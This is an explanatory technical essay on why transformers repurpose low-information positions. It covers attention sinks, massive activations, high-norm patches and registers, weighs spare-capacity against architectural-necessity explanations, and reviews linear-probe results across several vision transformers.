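# Spare Capacity or Architectural Necessity: Why Neural Networks Repurpose Low-Information Positions

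## Attention, the residual stream and the positions that networks repurpose

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items, such as pieces of text or squares cut from an image, and repeatedly updates a vector for each one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Nearly all large language models now use it, as do many systems that classify or generate images.

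Training often gives a few positions in a sequence unusual properties. The first token of a text may receive most of the attention in the network even though it has no particular meaning, and a patch of plain background in an image may end up with a vector many times longer than its neighbours'. The content of these low-information positions adds little to the task, but the network learns to use them for something else. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because the network has spare capacity or because the architecture requires it, and the disagreement depends on a few details of how the network works.

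### From an input to a sequence of positions

A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words). An embedding table then maps each token to a vector, which has 512 numbers in the original transformer and thousands in large models. A position is one slot in the resulting sequence, with its own vector at every layer. Researchers use "token" to mean both the slot and the text in it.

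*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) turns an image into a sequence by cutting its H × W pixels into square patches P pixels on a side, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 256 × 256 colour image with 16-pixel patches becomes 256 positions. Each starts as a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of the network's working width. The model, called the vision transformer, adds a learned position embedding to each vector to record where the patch came from. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no part of the image, and its final state serves as the summary for classification. Vision transformers therefore had a position with no content of its own from the start, though its job was prescribed.

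### Attention

Attention is the only step at which positions exchange information. At each position the network multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it can see. The higher the product, the more of the other position's value goes into the output. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, Vaswani and colleagues write this as

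$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The division offsets a side effect of long vectors: if the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and large products push the softmax towards its extremes. The softmax turns the scores $s_{ij}$ of position i into weights:

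$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m}e^{s_{im}}}$$

Attention scores of 3, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Scores of −10, −10 and −10 give weights of one third each, as three scores of 10 would, because only the differences between scores matter. The weights are always positive and sum to one, even when none of the positions being attended to holds useful information.

Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the heads can be treated as independent, each adding its own result to the position's vector. It also distinguished where a head reads, which depends on queries and keys, from what it carries over, which depends on the value and output matrices.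 A head can therefore put nearly all its weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero, and so have almost no effect. This can be called parking attention.

### What a position can see

In bidirectional attention, every position can attend to every other. Vision transformers use it, as does BERT, a 2018 language model trained to fill in missing words. In causal attention, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The layer adds −∞ to the score of every later position before the softmax, so those positions get zero weight. Models that generate text one token at a time, such as the GPT and Llama families, use causal attention because otherwise they could copy the next token during training instead of predicting it.

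Under a causal mask, every later position can attend to the first token, but the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is always 1. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) points out that its vector at each layer is therefore a function of its own word embedding alone. It cannot hold a summary of the text because it receives no information from the other tokens. A background patch in a bidirectional model can receive information from every other patch, so storing information about the whole input might explain why the network repurposes it, but that explanation cannot apply to the first token of a causal model.

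### The residual stream and normalization

After attention comes a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each position separately. Neither kind of block replaces the vector at a position. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the running sum is the residual stream. If $H_0$ holds the initial vectors of all positions and $F_j$ is the j-th block, the stream after $\ell$ blocks of a modern transformer is

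$$H_\ell = H_0+\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}F_j\big(\mathrm{norm}(H_{j-1})\big)$$

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel in which whatever one block writes stays until another block deletes it, for instance by writing the negative. They also expect room in the stream to be scarce. A single feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their output. If they are right, an idle position would be valuable, since its vector has as many dimensions as any other position's.

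The "norm" in the formula is a rescaling step. Llama models use a version called RMSNorm, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write (leaving out a learned scale) as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of the vector. Every output has length $\sqrt{d}$, so the next block receives the vector's direction but not its original length. With four coordinates, (1, 1, 1, 1) passes through unchanged, while (100, 1, 1, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02). Both outputs have length 2, but the large coordinate in the second has shrunk the other three almost to zero.

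The placement of the rescaling also matters. The original transformer normalized after each addition, which rescaled the stream at every block. Vision transformers and most current language models are "pre-norm", meaning they normalize only the copy that a block reads and leave the running sum unscaled. The vector at one position can therefore grow to a hundred times the usual length and stay that way for dozens of layers.

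### High-norm patches and registers

Registers predate the problem they became known for. Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues (2020) thought that spreading information about a whole sentence over the vectors of its individual words blurred that information. In *Memory Transformer*, they put trainable memory tokens, with no text in them, in front of the input to a translation model. With 20 of these tokens, a six-layer model's score on German-to-English translation rose from 24.65 to 25.58 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. When they removed the tokens from the trained model, the score fell to 3.87, so the network had come to rely on them.

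Three years later, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) arrived at the same device in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* while investigating why DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, did badly with a method that finds objects from a network's internal features. Most of DINOv2's patch vectors had a norm below 100 at the output, but 2.37% exceeded 150, and these tended to come from patches of uniform background that closely resembled their neighbours. Simple classifiers could recover less about the patch from these vectors than from ordinary ones, but more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues inferred that the network had reused these positions as storage.

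They eliminated the high-norm patches by training the network with a few extra positions, which they called registers. Each register starts from a learned vector, carries no image content and is discarded at the output. The researchers credit Burtsev and colleagues with the mechanism, and *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) likewise treats memory tokens and registers as one architectural idea with two separate histories.

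### Attention sinks and massive activations

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted to run language models on endless text by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. The models broke down as soon as the first few tokens were dropped from memory. In Llama-2-7B, they saw that heads throughout the layers above the bottom two attended heavily to the first token, whether or not it was relevant. They called such a position an attention sink.

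"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tested whether the content of the first tokens mattered by replacing the first four with line breaks. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 5.40 for Llama-2-13B with the original four tokens in memory, 5.60 with the line breaks, and 5,158 with neither in memory. The benefit came almost entirely from the tokens' position in the sequence, which is a fairly strong reason to call that position low-information.

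*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, traces this behaviour back to early work on BERT, where heads often placed over half their attention on special tokens such as the separator between two segments of text. Because BERT is bidirectional, there was no particular reason for its sinks to form at the start.

Gu and colleagues later quantified this observation with the sink ratio, the share of heads that have an attention sink. They count a head as having a sink if the attention that the first token receives, averaged over all positions including its own, exceeds 0.3. The sink ratio was 99% in LLaMA3-8B and 77% in GPT2-XL, though they concede that they have no principled reason for choosing 0.3 as the threshold.

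In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that when LLaMA2-7B was given a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a middle layer were enormous. The largest was about 2,000, while the median was 0.2. These massive activations always appeared in the same two vector coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The paper loosely defines an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median.

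The values barely changed from one text to another, so Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that the network uses them as constants, and that tokens with little meaning are a "low-cost" place to keep them. Newer models also have these values. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes some in Google's Gemma-3 that are large enough to overflow a 16-bit number format with a maximum near 65,500. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) still call the phenomenon "pervasive".

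In a typical language model, the first token has a few massive activations, which give its vector a high norm, and it is also the attention sink. These three properties are distinct. A massive activation is a very large value in a single coordinate, a high norm is a property of the whole vector, and a sink is a position to which other positions assign a lot of attention weight. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that the overlap is largely a by-product of the pre-norm design. There is a similar dispute over registers, which Darcet and colleagues interpret as storage for information about the image and Sun, Chen and colleagues interpret as another set of fixed constants.

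### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which can generate images, provide a useful comparison. They learn to reverse a process that gradually turns an image into noise, as the survey *Diffusion Models in Vision* (2022) explains. To make a new image, a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the network predicts the clean image, the noise in the current image, or a slightly less noisy version, according to *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

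A diffusion transformer works on patches, cut either from the pixels or from a compressed "latent" version of the image. It has to produce an output for every patch, including a patch of sky whose contents a classifier could discard. Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, think this is why they found no lasting high-norm patches in such models, since the training loss covers the output at every patch and exempts only the registers. But *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports outliers in the intermediate layers, so whether diffusion transformers lack these patches is in dispute.

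### The question

The spare-capacity explanation follows Darcet and colleagues' account of DINOv2, in which a large network, after enough training, learns which positions it can do without and reuses them. The necessity explanation starts from Xiao and colleagues' remark that softmax weights have to sum to one. Unneeded attention must therefore go to some position, even if none is spare. Su and colleagues list whether sinks are necessary among the questions that the field has yet to explore properly.

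The two explanations may also be right about different functions, since storing information about the input, absorbing unneeded attention and carrying a very large norm are separate. Which of these functions end up at a low-information position because it has spare capacity, and which would attention, normalization and the residual stream require some position to perform anyway?

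## What each explanation claims and what would count against it

The spare-capacity explanation is that a network repurposes a low-information position because it has positions or parameters it does not otherwise need. The necessity explanation is that the architecture creates a need to repurpose some position, whether or not any is idle. Both are hard to test in that form because "spare" and "need" each cover several claims, and evidence for one claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

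### Spare positions and spare parameters

A network has spare positions when parts of its input are redundant. A photograph of a boat under a clear sky gives a vision transformer dozens of nearly identical patches, and it can discard the content of one of them and lose almost no information. A network has spare parameters when it has more weights than its task requires. The two vary independently, so a tiny model may receive a picture that is mostly sky, and a huge model may receive one in which every patch matters.

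Darcet and colleagues combined a claim about positions with one about parameters when they attributed the reuse of "redundant" patches to "large, sufficiently trained" models. But a large model doesn't necessarily have spare parameters. The reuse reflects spare capacity in the ordinary sense only if large models reuse patches because they have weights left over. They might instead do so because spotting and reusing a redundant patch is a skill that small models fail to learn.

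Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that a sink forms when an attention head's key vectors have enough dimensions to keep the sink's key well apart from the others. If so, wider heads would produce more sinks even in a model with no spare capacity.

The spare-capacity explanation also assumes that the network has too little room for information about the whole image and more patches than it needs. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) restates Darcet and colleagues' argument as one about large models "seeking additional space for internal computations", which they would not need if they had plenty of room everywhere.

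Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, offer a version of the spare-capacity explanation that depends on spare positions but not on model size. They argue that a label for the whole image gives the network no guidance about individual patches, and that global attention lets information about the object spread to any patch. Background patches are plentiful, so using them to represent the image is a shortcut. This "lazy aggregation" should start early in training and weaken if the image has fewer background patches or if each patch can attend only to its neighbours.

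### Three strengths of necessity

Strict necessity means that no network of a given design can do the task without repurposing a low-information position. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves such a claim for one synthetic task. A strict claim applies only to a specified design, task and level of accuracy, so a single network that meets all three conditions without a sink refutes it.

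A weaker claim is that training reliably produces such a position although alternatives exist. Ran-Milo calls this an inductive bias, meaning that the model class and the optimizer make solutions with sinks more likely. One sink-free network would not refute this claim, but if a modest change to the training recipe removed sinks without hurting performance, that would show the bias is easy to avoid.

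The third claim is only that removing the position from a trained model makes it fail. This is the easiest claim to demonstrate, and it implies neither of the other two. Burtsev and colleagues' translation model translated far worse when its memory tokens were removed, but a model trained without them did nearly as well as the intact one, so the task did not require them.

Arguments for necessity sometimes shift between these strengths. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks must do something important because they are widespread and emerge from training without any built-in preference for them. But training can also reliably produce by-products. The paper's better argument is that sinks stop attention from blending the tokens' vectors until the vectors are hard to tell apart. That would make sinks useful in deep models with long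 inputs, but it wouldn't show that nothing else could do the same job.

### Three functions that need separate explanations

A position can store global state, park attention, or carry a large norm. Attention maps alone cannot distinguish storage from parking, because in both cases many positions attend to one. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by looking at the sink's value vector.

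Suppose a head gives at least 1 − ε of its attention to position s and its output has length at most δ. If $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector, the other positions can contribute at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$, so the sink's own value vector $v_s$ must satisfy

$$\lVert v_s\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and a longest value vector of length 1, the limit is about 0.063. A head that puts nearly all its attention on one position and does nothing must therefore be attending to a position with a tiny value vector. Fesser and colleagues call this an adaptive no-op because the same head can act at some positions and do nothing at others.

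If a sink's value vector is of ordinary size, every position that attends to the sink receives roughly the same vector, scaled by its attention weight. Fesser and colleagues call this a broadcast. Sharing global state through a sink requires a broadcast, but a broadcast does not prove that global state is being shared, because the vector could be the same for every image. The vector must also change with the image in a way that carries information about it.

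Even then, the network might not be using the position as storage. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) argue in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* that global information leaks into patches from the class token. Softmax always gives the class token some weight, so every patch keeps receiving a little of its information. They analyse a simplified network with only attention and residual connections, in which the class token's direction stays fixed. If every patch gives the class token at least a share ε of its attention, each layer multiplies the relative distance between patches and class token by at most 1 − ε/2. With ε = 0.1, at most 29% of the distance remains after 24 layers.

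This account fits neither explanation well, because the architecture permits the effect but the network does not need it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation applies to all patches and so cannot explain why only a few become outliers. If the account is right, blocking patches from attending to the class token should prevent the outliers, even though this gives the network no other place to store information.

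The large norm needs its own explanation. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that extreme values are useful because normalization lets one huge coordinate shrink all the others. If so, removing normalization should eliminate the extreme values but hurt training. Clipping the values while keeping normalization should also hurt training, but a learned gate that does the rescaling directly should reduce the extreme values without hurting training.

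None of this is specific to low-information positions. Qiu and colleagues apply the argument to coordinates that are large at most positions in a text, which they call residual sinks. The argument also depends on normalization of the residual stream, whereas the need for parking comes from the softmax. A proof that parking is necessary would therefore have little bearing on large norms.

### An image with a blank sky

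In a hypothetical image of 64 patches, 40 show blank sky and 24 show a boat and water. A vision transformer has to identify the boat. One of its heads links pieces of the mast, which appears in only four patches, so the head has nothing useful to add at the other 60. Softmax still forces the attention weights at each of those 60 positions to sum to 1. Spreading the weights evenly would add an irrelevant average of the whole image to each position, while putting them all on one patch with a tiny value vector would add almost nothing.

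The spare-capacity explanation says a sky patch becomes unusual because the network can overwrite it while losing little information, perhaps with a summary such as "boat, daylight, calm sea". The necessity explanation says the mast head's attention has to go somewhere, and a sky patch happens to serve. Both predict the same result for this image, so telling them apart requires changing the image or the network.

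Suppose buildings fill the sky and no two patches look alike. If spare positions cause the repurposing, it should stop or shrink. If the cause is that the mast-detecting head needs somewhere to put its attention, the head should use another position, such as the class token or a dull patch of water, and the network may lose some useful detail there.

Now restore the sky and change the attention rule. One variant in Su and colleagues' survey adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

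$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1+\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Ordinary softmax turns three scores of −10 into weights of one third each, but the weights now sum to about 0.00014. Because the mast head can give almost no attention to any patch, it should stop placing unneeded attention on the sky, even though 40 idle patches are still available. Any summary stored there should remain, because the network still uses it.

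One way to test whether spare parameters cause the repurposing is to shrink the network while keeping the same image and ordinary softmax. If they do, the repurposing should fade. The other explanations predict that it will continue, provided the smaller network can still learn it, because the image still contains sky and softmax still forces the mast head to put its attention somewhere.

### What each explanation predicts

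| Change | Spare capacity | Necessity | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Repurposing fades if parameters are the cause, continues if positions are | Continues, perhaps more weakly | Only from spare parameters |
| Longer training | Appears once the network can recognize redundant positions | Appears once heads have learned jobs that they sometimes need to switch off | Poorly |
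| No redundant positions in the input | Stops, at little cost | Moves to another position, possibly at a cost | Yes |
| Registers added | Activity moves into the registers | Activity moves into the registers | No |
| Attention weights can sum to less than one | Storage continues | Parking stops | Yes, for parking |
| Position removed from a finished model | Stored information is lost | Heads lose their parking place | Only with a check of what was lost |
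| Every position graded | Stops, or survives only in middle layers | Some position still serves, or performance suffers | Partly |

The effect of adding registers is the best-known observation that fits both explanations. A register has no content, so overwriting it loses even less than overwriting a patch of sky, and it is equally suitable for receiving attention that isn't needed elsewhere. If outliers leave the patches when registers are added, that shows the role can move, but not why it exists. Test-time registers have the same limitation. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) edits the neurons that create high-norm tokens in a trained model to imitate registers. Success would show that the new position did not have to learn anything, but it would be little evidence of why the network produces the activity.

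Model size is almost as ambiguous. Barbero and colleagues bound how strongly one token can affect another by adding up the products of attention weights along every path through the layers. Deeper models and longer texts have more paths, so Barbero and colleagues also expect stronger sinks in larger models, but for a reason unrelated to spare parameters. A sink in a very small model would be more informative because it would count against the idea that only oversized networks form sinks.

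Comparing two ways of removing a sink can help show whether it only absorbs attention or also contributes through its value vector. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the sink and 0.1 to everything else. Deleting the sink forces the remaining weights to sum to one, which multiplies each of them by ten and can do damage even if the sink contributed nothing. Setting the sink's value vector to zero removes its contribution but leaves the other weights unchanged. If only deletion does damage, the sink was just absorbing attention. If zeroing does damage too, the sink's contribution mattered, though that contribution could still be constant.

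Applying the training loss at every position is an imperfect test, because it constrains the output and not the layers before it. A network could use a patch for something else in the middle layers and restore its content by the end. A network can also score well at some positions without keeping much information there. As Gu and colleagues describe language-model training, the first token is never a prediction target, but the vector at its position must still predict the second token. One token is weak evidence about the next, so the network loses little accuracy by using that position for something else. DINOv2 is an intermediate case. Baxevanakis and colleagues note that part of its training loss is for predicting the content of masked patches, which encourages patches to keep local information.

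### The combined view

The explanations are compatible if the architecture creates the need and spare capacity determines which positions the network uses to meet it. In the toy image, softmax forces the mast head to put its unneeded attention somewhere, and the head uses a sky patch because the sky is blank. Starodubcev and colleagues argue similarly that pixel-based diffusion models benefit from high-norm positions, and that ungraded registers provide "convenient slots" for them.

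The demand for parking comes from the rule that attention weights sum to one, and the demand for a large norm may come from normalization. The demand for storage more likely comes from the task, together with the lack of any other route for sharing information about the whole input. Fesser and colleagues designed such a route, which pools all positions into one vector and adds that vector back to each position through a gate. Because the vector occupies no position, it could in principle remove the demand for storage without providing a register.

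On the combined view, removing the architectural demand should end the repurposing even when idle positions are plentiful. Removing the idle positions should only move the repurposing elsewhere, probably with some loss of performance. Ran-Milo similarly expects that if researchers penalize sinks but keep softmax, the network may rebuild the sink at another position, head or layer. If removing the idle positions ended the repurposing without hurting performance, there was probably no architectural demand.

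It would also count against the view if networks regularly overwrote informative positions while idle ones were available. But the view has to allow for the causal mask in language models. A full stop at the end of a text may be as uninformative as the first token, but the positions before it can't attend to it.

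## Where high-norm patches form in vision transformers and what they hold

Most of the evidence for the spare-capacity explanation comes from DINOv2-g, the largest DINOv2 model, with 40 layers and about 1.1 billion parameters. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses redundant patches to "store, process and retrieve global information". Later work has mostly confirmed their measurements, but their conclusion is harder to defend because a patch can contain information that the network never retrieves.

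### Which patches become outliers

Darcet and colleagues chose their norm cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37% of patches exceeded it. The exact cutoff matters little for DINOv2-g, because its outliers form a separate group, but other networks need their own. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that most norms in DeiT3-S, a small model trained on labelled photographs, lie between 200 and 900, so a cutoff of 150 would count almost every patch as an outlier.

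To find out what the outliers have in common, Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with the patches above, below, left and right. They computed the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) between the patches' vectors straight after the embedding step. Attention has not yet passed information between patches at that stage, so a high similarity means that neighbouring pieces of the picture look alike. The patches that later became outliers were much more similar to their neighbours than the rest. When Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the test on DINOv2-g, outliers were about 2.5 times as likely as normal patches to lie in areas where neighbouring patches look alike.

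Redundancy doesn't fully determine which patches become outliers. Background fills far more than 2.37% of a typical photograph, so most redundant patches stay normal. Outliers also cluster near the edges of the image, which Darcet and colleagues attribute to photographers centring their subjects. In the released DINOv2 model, they fell into vertical stripes as well. The stripes match a flaw in the training code, which shrank a 16 × 16 map of position embeddings to 7 × 7 without smoothing it first. Models trained with smoothing had no stripes, so the content of the patches can't fully explain where outliers form.

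*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* traces the large norms to a few neurons in the feed-forward blocks. In DINOv2-L, which has 24 layers, the norms jump at layer 17, where fewer than 25 neurons are far more active at outlier patches than elsewhere. Copying these neurons' highest activations to another patch and setting them to zero everywhere else moves the outlier to that patch, whatever it shows. The researchers also used this method to arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Since the mechanism works anywhere in the image, something in training must direct it towards blank areas.

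Outliers probably form on uninformative patches because an outlier appears to erase whatever its patch contained, which would do harm on an informative patch and almost none on a piece of sky. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, often misclassifies a photograph of an object when the name of a different object is written on it. These attacks worked 50.5% of the time. When researchers moved the outliers onto the writing, the success rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the text (7.6%). This is good evidence for the part of the spare-capacity explanation that concerns spare positions.

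Shi and colleagues provide more evidence that such patches are dispensable. They ranked patches by how similar their final vectors were to the class token, and the most similar were mostly background. Deleting the half of the patches most similar to the class token from the input image barely changed the accuracy of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), and in one model accuracy rose by 1.2 points. Accuracy fell steeply when they deleted the least similar patches. However, this experiment removes patches before the network can write anything there, so it shows only that their original content was unnecessary.

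Whether outliers appear also depends on the training objective. Darcet and colleagues found none in the original DINO or in the masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. They suspect that MAE lacks them because its loss applies only to individual patches, not to a summary of the image. Sun, Chen and colleagues report that MAE does have a coordinate with large values, but the values are large at every patch, so no patch stands out. Model size and training time also affect whether outliers appear. *DINOv3* (2025) reports high-norm patches, again mostly in the background, in a 7-billion-parameter model.

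### What linear probes recover

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression model trained on a network's internal vectors while the network stays fixed. If the probe can predict some property of the input, the vectors contain information about that property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Darcet and colleagues used two probes to test for local information. The first predicted a patch's position in the image, which the position embeddings supply at the network's input. It was correct for 41.7% of normal patches and 22.8% of outliers, with average errors of 0.79 and 5.09 patches respectively. The second reconstructed the patch's pixels, with an error of 18.38 for normal patches and 25.23 for outliers. The gap in pixel error is stronger evidence than its size suggests, because outliers tend to appear in uniform areas such as plain sky, which should be easier than average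 to reconstruct.

To test for global information, they picked one patch at random from each image, either normal or an outlier, and trained a logistic regression to predict the image's class from that patch's vector alone. On Aircraft, which requires telling aircraft models apart, accuracy was 17.1% from a normal patch and 79.1% from an outlier, compared with 87.3% from the class token. On a similar dataset of cars, the figures were 10.8%, 85.2% and 91.5%. The random choice of patch made little difference on Aircraft, where the standard deviation was 0.5 points for both kinds of patch.

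On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, at 65.8% from a normal patch and 69.0% from an outlier. Baxevanakis and colleagues found a larger gap in the same model, at 50.0% and 68.3%, and *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports 73.3% from a central patch and 84.5% from an outlier in DINOv2-L. The studies sampled patches differently, so the gaps aren't comparable, but the outlier scored higher each time.

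A single normal patch was also enough to identify the right class out of 1,000 at least half the time, so global information is present all over the image by the end of the network. Outliers have more of this information, or have it in a form that is easier to read.

### The 2026 replication

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated these tests on publicly released models. They used DINOv2-g, its small version DINOv2-S, DeiT3-M (a medium-sized model trained on labels), and OpenCLIP-B (an open counterpart of CLIP). They also included Swin-S and PVT-b2, which process images differently.

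They counted the top 2% of patches by norm in each model as outliers, instead of using a fixed cutoff. This labels some patches as outliers even in DINOv2-S, whose norms show no separate high group. DINOv2-S is therefore a useful control, since a difference found there cannot be due to real outliers.

| Model | Position accuracy, normal / outlier (%) | Average position error, normal / outlier (patches) | Pixel error, normal / outlier | Image classification, normal / outlier (%) |
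|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | 45.48 / 7.60 | 0.67 / 7.41 | 337 / 926 | 50.04 / 68.33 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.05 / 19.18 | 1.07 / 1.27 | 383 / 522 | 55.61 / 57.00 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.53 / 7.05 | 4.29 / 3.88 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.18 / 78.96 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.76 / 8.19 | 3.87 / 6.38 | 573 / 984 | 59.22 / 69.48 |
| Swin-S | 19.44 / 13.38 | 2.67 / 2.59 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.12 / 76.16 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.84 / 100.00 | 1.21 / 0 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.29 / 63.54 |

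The original findings held for DINOv2-g, with an even larger loss of position information than Darcet and colleagues had found. DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B showed the same pattern on two of the three tasks, with outliers about 10 points better for classifying the image and much worse for reconstructing pixels. In both models the outliers also resembled their neighbours. In DINOv2-S, the top 2% of patches by norm had almost no advantage in classification, and the neighbour pattern was reversed. These patches still did almost nine points worse on position, so a gap of that size can occur without real outliers.

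The position results for the other two standard models don't fit the original claim. In DeiT3-M, the probe's accuracy was nearly equal for outliers and normal patches, and its average error was slightly smaller for outliers. In OpenCLIP-B, the probe located outliers exactly more often than normal patches (8.19% of the time against 6.76%), but its average error on outliers was 6.38 patches, worse than the 5.35 from always guessing the centre of the image. Baxevanakis and colleagues count OpenCLIP-B as support for the original claim, although its accuracy result, the measure they say they prefer, is evidence against it.

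One possible explanation is that OpenCLIP-B's outliers occur mostly at a few positions in the grid. A probe could then identify an outlier by its unusual values and predict the most common outlier position. That prediction would sometimes be exactly right and otherwise far off, even if the vector retained no information about its own position. Counting the outliers at each position would test this. The same problem could inflate the 22.8% in the original study, since DINOv2's outliers also occur more often at some positions than others.

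The replication also shows that the class token in DINOv2-L sometimes attends strongly to a patch with an ordinary norm. Darcet and colleagues had used "artifact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" interchangeably, which works for DINOv2-g because its attention and norm maps look nearly identical.

### Why Swin and PVT divide the work differently

A standard vision transformer keeps the same grid of patches throughout and lets every patch attend to every other. Swin and PVT are hierarchical models, which begin with small patches and merge them in stages, so the final grid is coarse. Swin restricts attention to small windows, which shift between layers so that information can gradually cross their borders. PVT lets patches attend across the image, but to a downsampled set of keys and values. Neither model has a class token, and both classify an image by averaging all the final patch vectors.

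High-norm patches occur in both Swin-S and PVT-b2, but Darcet and colleagues' account of where they form and what they hold largely fails for these models. Swin-S's outliers gather in coherent regions of the image and are only slightly more similar to their neighbours than normal patches are. They are better than normal patches for reconstructing pixels and marginally better for classification. PVT-b2's outliers have no link with redundancy and do worse than normal patches on both tasks.

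Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the differences to windowed attention and patch merging. Averaging the final patches probably matters too, because when each patch counts equally towards the classification, training pushes all of them to carry information about the class, and there is less reason to concentrate it in a few. Consistent with this, normal patches in Swin-S classify images unusually well, at 74%. Swin-S also has no class token from which global information could leak into particular patches.

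Shi and colleagues tested the effect of windowed attention in a small standard vision transformer. The patch most similar to the class token fell inside the box around the main object in 50.1% of images with ordinary attention, and in 59.8% with windowed attention in every layer. Classification accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9% with windowed attention. Unrestricted attention therefore helps to spread information about the object into the background, although they measured similarity rather than norm.

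The oddest result in the replication is that the probe locates 100% of outlier patches in PVT-b2 but only 38% of normal ones. Baxevanakis and colleagues point out that PVT's convolutions mix neighbouring positions and preserve the layout of the image, but normal patches pass through the same convolutions. The small grid may be a simpler explanation. PVT's final grid has 7 × 7 = 49 positions, so the top 2% amounts to about one patch per image. If that patch is always in the same corner or edge position, the probe can score 100% by predicting that position every time. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that accuracy rises steadily as the definition of an outlier narrows from the top half of patches to the top 2%, as expected if outliers occupy fewer and fewer positions. The result is therefore weak evidence that high-norm patches in PVT specialize in storing position.

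### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

Researchers have long warned that a high probe score doesn't show that a network uses the information the probe finds. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls it well established that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether it has a causal role. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a vector can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step accesses. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses the usual defence of linear probes, which is that a simple probe is more likely than a complex one to find features that the network uses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a related philosophical distinction. It requires both that an internal state carry information and that the system be able to exploit it, and it treats successful probing as evidence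 of both. But a network that is able to exploit information may never do so.

Outliers fail the tests for position and pixels and do well on image classification, but a patch could get the same results even if no other part of the network used it. This would happen if the patch had lost its own content and attended widely across the image.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Let there be two classes of image, and let the patch's vector contain a global signal of +β for one class and −β for the other. The patch's own content is irrelevant to the class, so it acts as random noise, here with a normal distribution and standard deviation σ. The best linear probe then has an accuracy of

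$$\Phi\left(\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With β = 0.5 and σ = 1, the probe is right 69% of the time. If the patch loses three quarters of its own content, so that σ = 0.25, accuracy rises to 98%. The amount of global signal is the same in both cases, and only the noise around it has gone. The probe cannot tell a patch that has stored more about the image from one that has kept less of anything else.

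In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, researchers added an extra token to DINOv2-L and moved the outlier activity into it. The token started as a vector of zeros and was not used in training. A probe on this token reached 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as on a real outlier and well above the 73.3% from a central patch. So a token can match an outlier patch on this probe without any initial content or training of its own. Outlier patches may still store a summary of the image, because the trained layers might write one to any token with those activations. A blank token without the activations would be a cleaner control.

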